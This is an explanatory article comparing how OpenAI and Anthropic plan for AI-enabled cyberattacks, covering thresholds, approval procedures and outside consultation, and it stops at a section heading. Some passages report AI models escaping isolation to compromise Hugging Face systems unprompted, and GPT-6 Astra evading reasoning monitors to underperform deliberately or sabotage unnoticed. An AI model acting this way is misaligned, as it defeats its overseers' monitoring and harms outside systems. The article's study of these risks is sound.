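# How AI developers write their cyber-risk plans, and whether outside security specialists help draft them

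## What is a cyber-risk preparedness plan?

A cyber-risk preparedness plan, or cyber-risk plan, is a published document in which an AI company explains how it will assess and limit the risk that its models enable or carry out cyberattacks. Most of these companies are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Such plans are recent. OpenAI (2023) issued a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and called it "a living document" on how the company would track catastrophic risks from its models and protect against them. These plans usually cover other risks besides cyberattacks. OpenAI's current framework also covers biological and chemical weapons and AI systems that speed up AI research.

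AI companies write these plans about products they sell, so readers have reason to ask whether outside security specialists helped draft the plans. Answering that requires some background on the attacks, the plans and the people involved.

### What an AI model can do in a cyberattack

Most attacks on computers use a flaw in software, called a vulnerability. The attacker also needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something such as run commands on the victim's machine. One exploit is rarely enough against a well-protected system. The attacker usually has to chain several together, move from machine to machine, avoid detection and reach the target.

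An AI model can help find flaws, write exploits or run the whole intrusion, and it may be good at one of these and poor at another. OpenAI reported in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that two models in that family, Sol and Terra, could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on their own against hardened targets, which are systems that have been deliberately secured.

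Defenders worry most about zero-days, flaws that have no patch because the people who could fix them do not know about them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company tested whether its next model, GPT-6 Astra, could find and use zero-days unaided. Staff gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary debugging tools, but no advice. Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the real product's protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It also broke through the protections of an operating system's kernel, or core, within 12 hours.

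Those are OpenAI's measurements of its own product, but there is some outside evidence too. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets, as OpenAI itself reports. The outside tests therefore support the steep rise in ability, but the evidence for its upper end comes mostly from OpenAI.

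A model can also do damage without a malicious person involved. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint from October 2026, describes an internal cybersecurity test in which the company's models ran with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls that isolated them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to target it.

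All these skills also help defenders, who have to find a flaw before they can fix it and often have to write an exploit to show that it is serious. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used a specialised model to find two flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Before Google fixed the problem, an attacker could have combined the flaws to escape the sandbox, the sealed compartment in which the browser runs code from websites.

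The numbers have since grown. In November 2026, Mehraj reported for Reuters in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* that OpenAI's researchers had used a newer model to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They had also used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Defenders can use these findings to decide what to repair, but attackers could use them equally well until the patches reach users.

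So a developer cannot train the ability away without also taking it from the people who do the repairs. Refusals have the same drawback. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes defenders who kept getting refusals while developers tried to avoid helping criminals. OpenAI responded with a programme that has tiers of access for approved defenders, described in its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

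### Four kinds of document

People use "plan" and "framework" loosely for four kinds of document with different purposes. OpenAI has published all four kinds, so it is a convenient source of examples.

A risk framework is a company's standing set of rules, built around capability thresholds. These are described levels of model ability that, once reached, oblige the developer to have stated protections in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two for cybersecurity, High and the more dangerous Critical. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, treats the thresholds and the responses they trigger as one of the document's two key parts, but doubts how much the text commits the company to. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version to replace the 2025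 text, which is version 2.

In a public policy plan, a company tells governments and the public what it thinks should happen in cyber defence and what it offers to contribute. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) has five "pillars", which range from putting capable models in the hands of trusted defenders to helping ordinary people spot scams. It contains no capability thresholds, so under this plan OpenAI would never have to hold back a model because of a test result. The October 2026 blueprint is also a public policy plan.

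Companies also write compliance documents to satisfy a law or an official code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The document's top cyber tier repeats the Critical threshold from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework almost word for word, but the document includes much smaller harms. It covers risks of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe only when thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or when economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

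A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. It is evidence of how the company used its plan, not a plan itself. The card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, applies OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to that model. Readers have to look there to find what OpenAI took as proof of a Critical ability, because the framework contains very little about the actual tests, as the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out.

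The distinction between a policy plan and a framework that sets thresholds matters when a company credits outside experts. OpenAI writes that "conversations with cybersecurity and national security experts" in government and large companies informed its April 2026 policy plan. That plan contains no thresholds, so the acknowledgement is not evidence about who helped word the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework.

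### From threat scenario to decision

Developers' risk frameworks follow much the same reasoning, partly because developers borrow from one another. In its framework, OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track, and that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's. In its compliance document, OpenAI also credits METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with first proposing this type of policy. The reasoning goes from a threat scenario to a capability threshold, then to a test, a safeguard and a decision, and Astra went through all of these steps.

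A threat scenario describes how serious harm could happen. OpenAI used three catastrophic scenarios for Astra: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that causes billions in losses. For each, staff asked how much the model would reduce the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker needs.

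The capability threshold is what a model would have to be able to do before such a scenario became markedly more likely. Setting it depends on judgements about security practice, such as which targets count as hardened and how much human help an attack can involve and still count as autonomous.

The next part of a plan is its tests, which are much narrower than the threshold they stand in for. OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance, and adds slower investigations by experts where it wants more evidence. Both kinds can mislead. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which the model must write exploits for a set of known flaws. OpenAI warned that memory may have inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, but recalled a different published flaw and used that to break in. OpenAI then built a new set from flaws that became public after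 the model's training data ended.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. In capture-the-flag exercises, the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025 and that a successor scored 76% three months later. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its internal capture-the-flag test because scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish between models.

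OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound, because better tools or prompts might draw out more ability. This is why it said on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not "rule out" a Critical rating for Astra. That doubt was enough for OpenAI to pause internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026).

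Safeguards are the measures that limit harm from a model, such as refusals, monitoring, access limits and protection of the model's files. They need their own tests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To check for unauthorised behaviour, the company planted decoy targets around very hard tasks and watched whether the model would attack those instead. Without its production safeguards, Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, and the company acknowledges that its checks will sometimes block legitimate work.

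Finally, someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The options include releasing the model, restricting it, asking for more tests and holding it back. For Astra, an internal advisory group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership approved a public launch, with the most advanced cyber functions limited at first to a small group of testers. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but there is no formula for what is sufficient, so people have to judge.

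### Where outsiders can take part

Someone from outside the company could enter this process at seven stages.

| Stage | What the outsider does | Drafting? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying threats | Describes who might attack, how, and where a model would help them | Yes |
| Wording thresholds | Advises on the level of ability that should trigger protections | Yes |
| Reviewing a draft | Comments on the text before the company adopts it | Yes |
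| Testing a model | Measures what the model can do | No |
| Testing safeguards | Tries to defeat refusals, monitoring or access limits | No |
| Advising on a release | Gives an opinion on the evidence before the decision | No |
| Reviewing an incident | Examines what went wrong after a failure or attack | No |

Drafting covers only identifying threats, wording thresholds and reviewing a draft. A company engages in drafting consultation when it asks for advice on these tasks before it adopts a plan. Irregular's work on Astra was model testing. The firm measured a model against challenges after the framework had taken effect. Red teaming, which means testing a model or its safeguards by trying to make them fail, is also not drafting.

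OpenAI held a two-day workshop on biological risks with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, who helped it define threats and choose tests for future models. This is a clear example of outsiders identifying threats. The company also surveyed 14 external experts when it chose provisional pass marks for some new biology tests, which is a borderline case. The survey resembles advice on thresholds, but a pass mark belongs to one test and can change from model to model, while a capability threshold is part of the framework.

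Advice that arrives after a company has adopted its plan can shape only the next version. Outsiders can also influence a plan without being consulted on its text. A tester's findings can lead a company to rewrite its plan even if nobody asks the tester about the wording. Similarly, OpenAI lists outside publications among the things it learned from when it revised its framework, but that doesn't show it consulted the people who wrote them.

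### Who counts as outside, and who as independent

An outside specialist is a person with professional cybersecurity expertise whom the developer does not employ. The term excludes a virologist on an advisory panel, who lacks that expertise, and a professional hacker on the developer's payroll. An independent specialist is an outside specialist who has no significant commercial tie to the developer.

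Board members don't fit these definitions well. A director with a career in security may not be an employee, but she shares responsibility for the company and is usually paid by it. Her review of a plan is therefore closer to internal control than to outside advice. At OpenAI, for example, a board committee oversees decisions under the framework, and the board can reverse them.

Paid advisers are outside specialists, but they are not independent if the fee is substantial. Parameter's *OpenAI warns new AI models could enable zero-day exploits and complex cyberattacks* describes OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council as bringing external cybersecurity professionals together with the company's own security teams. On that description, its members are outside specialists, but whether they are independent depends on what OpenAI pays them and on their other dealings with it. A testing firm that relies on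 developers' contracts for its income is in the same position.

Government officials take no share of a developer's profits and may know things about foreign attackers that no company knows. But their agencies can be customers, and OpenAI's April 2026 plan offers defenders at every level of government wider access to its cyber-capable models. An official's independence therefore has to be checked case by case.

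Private-sector customers are the hardest to classify. Banks, cloud providers and security companies see real attacks every day, so their advice on threats is useful. But they also want access to the strongest models, on good terms and preferably before their competitors, so they have a stake in the limits a developer sets. The "major commercial entities" whose experts OpenAI thanks in that plan may include such customers, but OpenAI does not name the entities in the acknowledgement.

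## How does OpenAI plan for cyberattacks, and who approves the plan?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains its rules for models with dangerous cyber abilities. An internal advisory group reviews changes to the framework, the chief executive or a designee approves them, and the board can reverse the decision. The same people decide whether a model that has crossed a threshold may go on sale.

### From four risk levels to two thresholds

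The beta version of December 2023 had four levels of cyber risk. OpenAI rated a model low if it helped attackers only with side tasks such as translation, and medium if it made skilled attackers much more productive, for example by halving the time they needed for important steps. A model rated high could build valuable exploits against hardened targets without human help, or carry out a whole operation given a detailed strategy. A model rated critical could find and exploit zero-days of every severity "across all software projects", or devise and execute a new kind of attack given only a goal. OpenAI admitted that these levels were speculative.

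Staff were to score each model twice, once without safeguards and once with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that score was high or below. OpenAI could therefore still release a model with dangerous skills if safeguards brought its score down to medium.

OpenAI abandoned this method in version 2, issued on April 15, 2025. In the list of changes, OpenAI called it "flawed" to rerun ability tests on a model with safeguards in place. One likely reason is that a model that has learned to refuse will score badly on a hacking test, even though an attacker may get the same help by rewording the request. Under version 2, staff first test what the model can do when it hardly ever refuses, then examine how well each safeguard works. OpenAI also dropped the low and medium levels because they had played no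 part in running the framework. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), presents the two remaining levels as thresholds tied to specific commitments.

Version 2 also has five criteria for the risks that OpenAI tracks most closely. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to repair. "Net new" excludes anything an attacker could already have done with the tools of 2021 at the same scale and cost. OpenAI judged that cyberattacks and the framework's two other tracked risks met all five criteria.

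OpenAI weakened some promises in version 2. Under the beta, independent auditors would check the test results, and the company would hold safety drills at least once a year. Under version 2, OpenAI decides case by case whether a model warrants outside evaluation, and it prioritises continuous red teaming over drills.

The Critical cyber threshold, however, became easier to reach, which makes the plan stricter. Version 2 replaced "all software projects" with "many" hardened systems. No tester could show that a model can break all software projects, but experts can use a handful of difficult targets to form a view on whether it can break many hardened systems, as OpenAI later did with Astra.

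### What High and Critical require

Under version 2, a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". One way is to automate whole attacks, which OpenAI calls "end-to-end" operations, on targets that are "reasonably hardened". Another is to find and exploit "operationally relevant" flaws automatically, meaning flaws that would be useful in a real attack. OpenAI lists these two ways after the word "including", so a model could also reach High in some other way.

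A model also reaches Critical if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that, when equipped with tools but given no human help, it can find zero-days of every severity and build working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given "only a high level desired goal".

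OpenAI reasons that a High model makes existing dangers worse, mainly by letting attackers run more attacks of a familiar kind, while a Critical model creates a danger with no ready precedent. A single person might use a Critical model to hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself. But the framework doesn't define "hardened" or "reasonably hardened", so much depends on how OpenAI's staff interpret those words.

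| Stage | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Security controls at OpenAI's High standard | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified Critical standards for safeguards and security; after that, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Large-scale use inside OpenAI | Safeguards against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions | The development safeguards apply, whatever the plans for release |
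| Release | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

OpenAI illustrates its High standard with examples of safeguards, which it says readers should not treat as a checklist for any launch. The security controls include strict limits on access to the model, multi-factor authentication, encryption, staff on call around the clock and regular outside audits. To address misuse, the company can argue that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For the risk of a misaligned model, it can show, for example, that the model lacks the network access or permissions to do harm.

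That leaves "sufficiently minimize" as the actual requirement. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High standard "super vague" because the phrase would suit any dangerous level of ability equally well. The objection seems right to me as far as the wording goes.

This criticism is weaker against the framework as a whole, because the author also welcomes one real addition. Version 2 covers the danger of misaligned models being used inside the company, which the beta discussed in a single sentence.

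In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet written its standard for Critical models. It promised to halt development of a Critical model only until it had specified suitable standards, and it does not need anyone else to agree that they are good enough. It also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

OpenAI can also lower its requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The argument for this clause is that holding back achieves less once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI included the last condition because companies could otherwise use each other's weaker safeguards to justify weakening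 their own.

### Who tests, who advises and who decides

In the beta, OpenAI assigned testing to a dedicated Preparedness team. The team designed and ran the evaluations, forecast future risks, proposed changes to the risk levels and sent a monthly report to the advisory group, the company's leadership and the board. In version 2, OpenAI says only that "our team" develops the evaluations.

It is now unclear from outside OpenAI who does this work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026. A Russian-language account of that report, *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), adds that the work on cyber and biological risks went to other OpenAI teams. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Neither account changes the written procedure, but if the newspaper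 is right, no single group now has the worst cyber scenarios as its main job.

The procedure has five steps under version 2, as OpenAI sets it out:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews that report. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation.
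3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff prepare a Safeguards Report. This sets out each way the harm could come about, the safeguards against it, how well they work and how much risk remains.
4. The group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or recommend stronger protections or a more limited release.
5. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designated person, makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk.

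The advisory group cannot block leadership's decisions. Leadership can reject its advice or act without consulting it, and OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the members, for one-year terms, and the chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. The beta version provided for consulting the board on these appointments, but version 2 does not. So the people who assess the danger are chosen by the person they advise, who is also responsible for the company's commercial success.

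The main check on that person is the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the board uses these powers after leadership has decided, and a reversal comes too late if customers already have the model. As smaller internal checks, OpenAI records the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results or report a suspected breach of the framework.

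OpenAI uses the same procedure to change the framework itself. Under the beta, a team that wanted a change had to submit the proposed wording with the evidence for and against it. Under the shorter rule in Version 2, the advisory group reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. OpenAI also promised to review the framework at least once a year, but it did not promise to publish the findings.

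### The compliance document of May 2026

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, but it did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks in the announcement. The new framework has three tiers for cyber offense, and the upper two closely follow the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels.

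| Tier | What the model can do | Nearest level in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help to active operations that use known methods | None |
| 2 | Gives small organisations substantial new ability by removing bottlenecks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | High |
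| 3 | Develops zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Critical |

OpenAI's examples of Tier 1 range from questions about published exploits to advice that helps a criminal campaign against several organisations last longer. OpenAI makes a general promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless further measures reduce it, but it does not list required safeguards for each tier. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a release.

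Seven parties may propose changes to this document: the Safety Advisory Group, the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. OpenAI's legal team runs the process and decides which updates are necessary. The company reassesses the document at least once every 12 months, and the legal team then considers changes in law, model capabilities and industry practice.

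Material changes go "for oversight" to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary responsible for compliance in the European Union. OpenAI must publish a changelog with its reasons within 30 days of the update. Although the passage is headed "Update and approval process", OpenAI does not say in it who gives final approval.

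Outsiders can follow this document more easily than the Preparedness Framework because it has a publication deadline and the Framework does not. But everyone on the list of proposers works for OpenAI or sits on its internal advisory group. Lawyers rather than security staff manage the revision, which makes sense for a text meant to satisfy the law. The chief information security officer, the proposer whose job is most directly about cyberattacks, can therefore suggest a change but does not control what happens to it.

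### The policy plans

OpenAI published *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* in December 2025, after capture-the-flag scores jumped between August and November. It responded to the jump by planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, which was a sensible precaution because safeguards take time to build. In February 2026, according to OpenAI's later account, the company released the first model that it treated as High.

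The post, however, describes High as the level at which a model can "develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" or "meaningfully assist" with complex and stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The first criterion is stricter than version 2 of the framework, under which automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws is enough. The second is looser, because a model can assist with an intrusion without automating it. OpenAI did not explain the difference. The framework is the better guide to where the line is, since OpenAI applies it to its models.

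In the post, OpenAI says it uses several layers of safeguards because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge and no single barrier can separate them. It trains its models to refuse clear abuse, monitors its products for suspicious activity and can switch a suspicious request to a weaker model. It also promised defenders special access to stronger abilities and announced the Frontier Risk Council.

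The April 2026 action plan extends the offer to defenders into a national programme. Its author of record is Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, and its five pillars are as follows:

- **Democratizing cyber defense.** OpenAI would give vetted defenders more capable and less restricted models, with stricter vetting for more powerful tools. Small hospitals, schools and water utilities would get help through intermediaries such as security vendors.
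- **Coordinating across government and industry.** Developers and governments would agree on the main threats and share intelligence faster. The government could lead a real-time coordination hub.
- **Strengthening security around frontier cyber capabilities.** OpenAI would protect its models from theft and leaks, including by its own employees.
- **Preserving visibility and control in deployment.** The company would watch for abuse after release and could cut quotas, ask users to verify themselves again or withdraw access.
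- **Enabling users to protect themselves.** ChatGPT would help people secure their accounts and recognise fraud. Users already sent it more than 15 million messages a month asking whether something was a scam.

OpenAI justifies the first pillar by predicting that powerful cyber models will almost certainly spread around the world whatever any one company does. It argues that limiting them to a few approved partners would therefore waste the defenders' head start. This argument is weaker if such models spread slowly, because wide access could then give attackers something they would not otherwise have had for years. Every additional user is another account to steal or misuse. OpenAI addresses this risk by varying access according to trust, and it was more cautious in practice than the plan's rhetoric suggests. Later in the year, it initially gave only small groups of users access to Astra's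 advanced cyber functions and GPT-6 Cyber.

The October 2026 blueprint is a policy plan too, so the rules for releasing a model remain in the Preparedness Framework.

### Astra and the first Critical rating

OpenAI applied those rules to Astra in August 2026. After a few days of new evaluations, it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model, and it announced this on August 7, within a day of reaching that conclusion. Every earlier model it had assessed for advanced cyber abilities, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had stayed at High. OpenAI moved to isolated testing environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption of the model's files. It also began using automated monitors to check Astra's written reasoning wherever the model acted as an agent, including in training. Work that met the new requirements could continue.

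OpenAI had already paused some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports that the pause lasted two weeks and affected the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run remained on hold, as did a significant number of Astra projects. Business Today reported that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that staff would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements.

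According to the August 18 post, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered most dangerous, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Under the new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If one of these finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

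OpenAI announced at the same time that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to connect safeguards "across training and deployment" and account for the environments in which future models operate. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that much of the existing document dates from 2023. Version 2 was still the latest known text in early November 2026. OpenAI was still using version 2's Critical threshold on September 1, when it repeated the wording in its decision on Astra.

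By then, Astra had also found and used two zero-days during OpenAI's test on 20 recently published flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. These exploits and the successful attacks on a hardened browser and operating system persuaded OpenAI that Astra had reached Critical. The company had restarted its large training run four days earlier, on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

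Whether OpenAI followed its own plan depends on how one reads the instruction to halt development. Read strictly, it required OpenAI to stop all work on Astra on August 7 and resume only after specifying a Critical standard. OpenAI writes in its compliance document that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. A more lenient reader could argue that OpenAI had not yet established that Astra was Critical, and that the controls it introduced in August were effectively the required standard. Version 2 gives some support to this reading because it does not state where or in what form OpenAI must specify the standard.

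The September 1 post comes closest to a published standard. OpenAI says there that its safeguards must robustly prevent attackers from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in critical systems or to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets. They must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. The post gives no pass mark for either aim. For example, it gives the share of forbidden cyber requests that Astra refused in tests, but not what share would have been too low. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it seems not to have done so.

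In OpenAI's favour, it published its doubts before it was certain and delayed valuable work. It also began requiring Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and even then restricted its use for an initial period. Few outsiders would have known about Astra's abilities in early August if OpenAI had kept quiet.

The release on September 3 exposed a weakness in one of the safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which is part of what the monitors read. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI points out that these conditions were artificial and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal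 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. These results offer some reassurance about Astra's ordinary conduct, but less about how well the monitors would work against a model that was trying to deceive them.

On November 5, OpenAI released a second model rated Critical, GPT-6 Cyber. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High. According to the Reuters report carried by CNA, OpenAI built the new model to find and exploit security flaws and released it first to selected customers in the most permissive tier of Daybreak, its access programme for defenders. Refusals can do less to prevent misuse when users are supposed to ask for exploits, so the model's safety depends more on choosing those users well and monitoring what they do. OpenAI planned to give every approved customer in that tier access over the following weeks.

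## How does Anthropic plan for cyberattacks, and who approves the plan?

Anthropic's main safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has no threshold for hacking. It covers four other abilities or uses of AI that call for stronger protection. A Claude model could therefore become as good at hacking as OpenAI's Critical threshold describes without triggering any rule about cyberattacks in the policy. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and was still the newest version on Anthropic's public list in mid-November.

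Anthropic deals with cyber risk in other ways, through a compliance document that California law requires, cyber safeguards built into its products, and model-by-model decisions about who gets access. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy itself, and the board approves them after consulting a separate body of trustees.

### From a named danger to a watch list

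In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2023) listed cyber threats and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as examples of misuse that could lead to catastrophe. It defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy used AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which Anthropic modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Models at higher levels needed stricter protection.

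A model reached ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, for example by making attacks cheaper or enabling new ones. That description was broad enough to include hacking. Once a model reached ASL-3, Anthropic had to guard its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal them. Anthropic also promised not to deploy the model until thorough red teaming found no risk of catastrophe. It would pause training if its safety work fell behind its models.

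But Anthropic had no cyber tests to go with the promise. It started with biological weapons and expected to work with specialists later to develop threat models for cyberattacks. Hacking ability could trigger ASL-3 in principle, but nobody outside the company could have said how much was needed.

In version 2.0 (October 2024), Anthropic replaced the general description with specific thresholds for weapons and for AI research. It put cyber operations on a separate list of abilities that "require significant investigation", as the online analysis *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out. By May 2025, cyber operations were the only item on that list. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines them as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples are finding new chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware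 and running large, hard-to-detect network intrusions.

Anthropic attached no required safeguards to this, although it reads like a threshold. It promised to assess the risk continuously, engage with cyber experts, and consider tiered access or phased releases for models with advanced cyber abilities. It also promised specialised tests, which could take place before release or after it, when they would be too late to stop a dangerous model from going on sale.

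Anthropic's argument for waiting was that strong protections might turn out to be unnecessary, perhaps because defenders would benefit from the same abilities. This was a fair point, since the technology can be used for both attack and defense. But if models improved faster than Anthropic revised its policy, there would be no rule in place.

Outsiders described the entry in conflicting ways. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, recorded it in *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) as ongoing assessment "without formal threshold". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs, printed the entry's definition in a table of its members' cyber thresholds in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The institute was right, because Anthropic wrote in the policy that it was choosing not to specify a threshold yet.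 Anyone who relied on the Forum's table would have credited Anthropic with a commitment it had never made. The table was also out of date within 11 days.

### What version 3 left out

Anthropic said in version 2.2 of its policy that a future version would settle the thresholds and safeguards for cyber operations. But when it rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 on February 24, 2026, it no longer listed cyber operations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, covers four categories of catastrophic risk that correspond to those in version 3.0, and cyberattacks are not among them.

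| Version | In effect from | How the policy treats cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | An example of catastrophic misuse, which could in principle trigger ASL-3 |
| 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 | On a watch list, with no threshold and no required safeguards |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No category of their own |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | No category of their own |

The current categories are as follows:

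- **Known types of chemical and biological weapons.** A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them.
- **New chemical and biological weapons.** A model could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.
- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** People rely heavily on AI systems that could carry out sabotage and so make a later global catastrophe more likely.
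- **Automated research.** AI could do or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself.

This may be partly because Anthropic now defines catastrophe more narrowly. In the current policy, the term refers to the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". An attack on banks or power companies could meet the 2023 definition by causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, yet fall far short of the current one.

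In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, the blogger thezvi says he understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own to count as a core threat. He still finds it "odd, even now" to leave them out, and thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them in practice.

Anthropic has made much the same case to governments, proposing in June 2026 that frontier developers should have to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks and disclose the results (Anthropic, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the proposal names four such risks, including the large-scale discovery of software vulnerabilities. Anthropic cited its Claude Mythos Preview model as evidence that the dangers were real. A month later, it issued version 3.4 of its policy, which still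 had no cyber category.

For each category, Anthropic's policy sets out what the company plans to do itself and, separately, what it recommends for the whole industry. The policy could have covered cyberattacks in the industry recommendations without committing Anthropic to anything on its own. This weakens one possible defense of the omission, that some protections work only if every developer adopts them and so belong in law, not in one company's policy.

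Anthropic's recommendations come closest to covering cyberattacks in the category of automated research. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic thinks a developer should make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a powerful state, will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, including through hacking. However, a model could be very good at breaking into computers long before it could automate research and trigger this recommendation.

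### Would a cyber category have forced Anthropic to stop?

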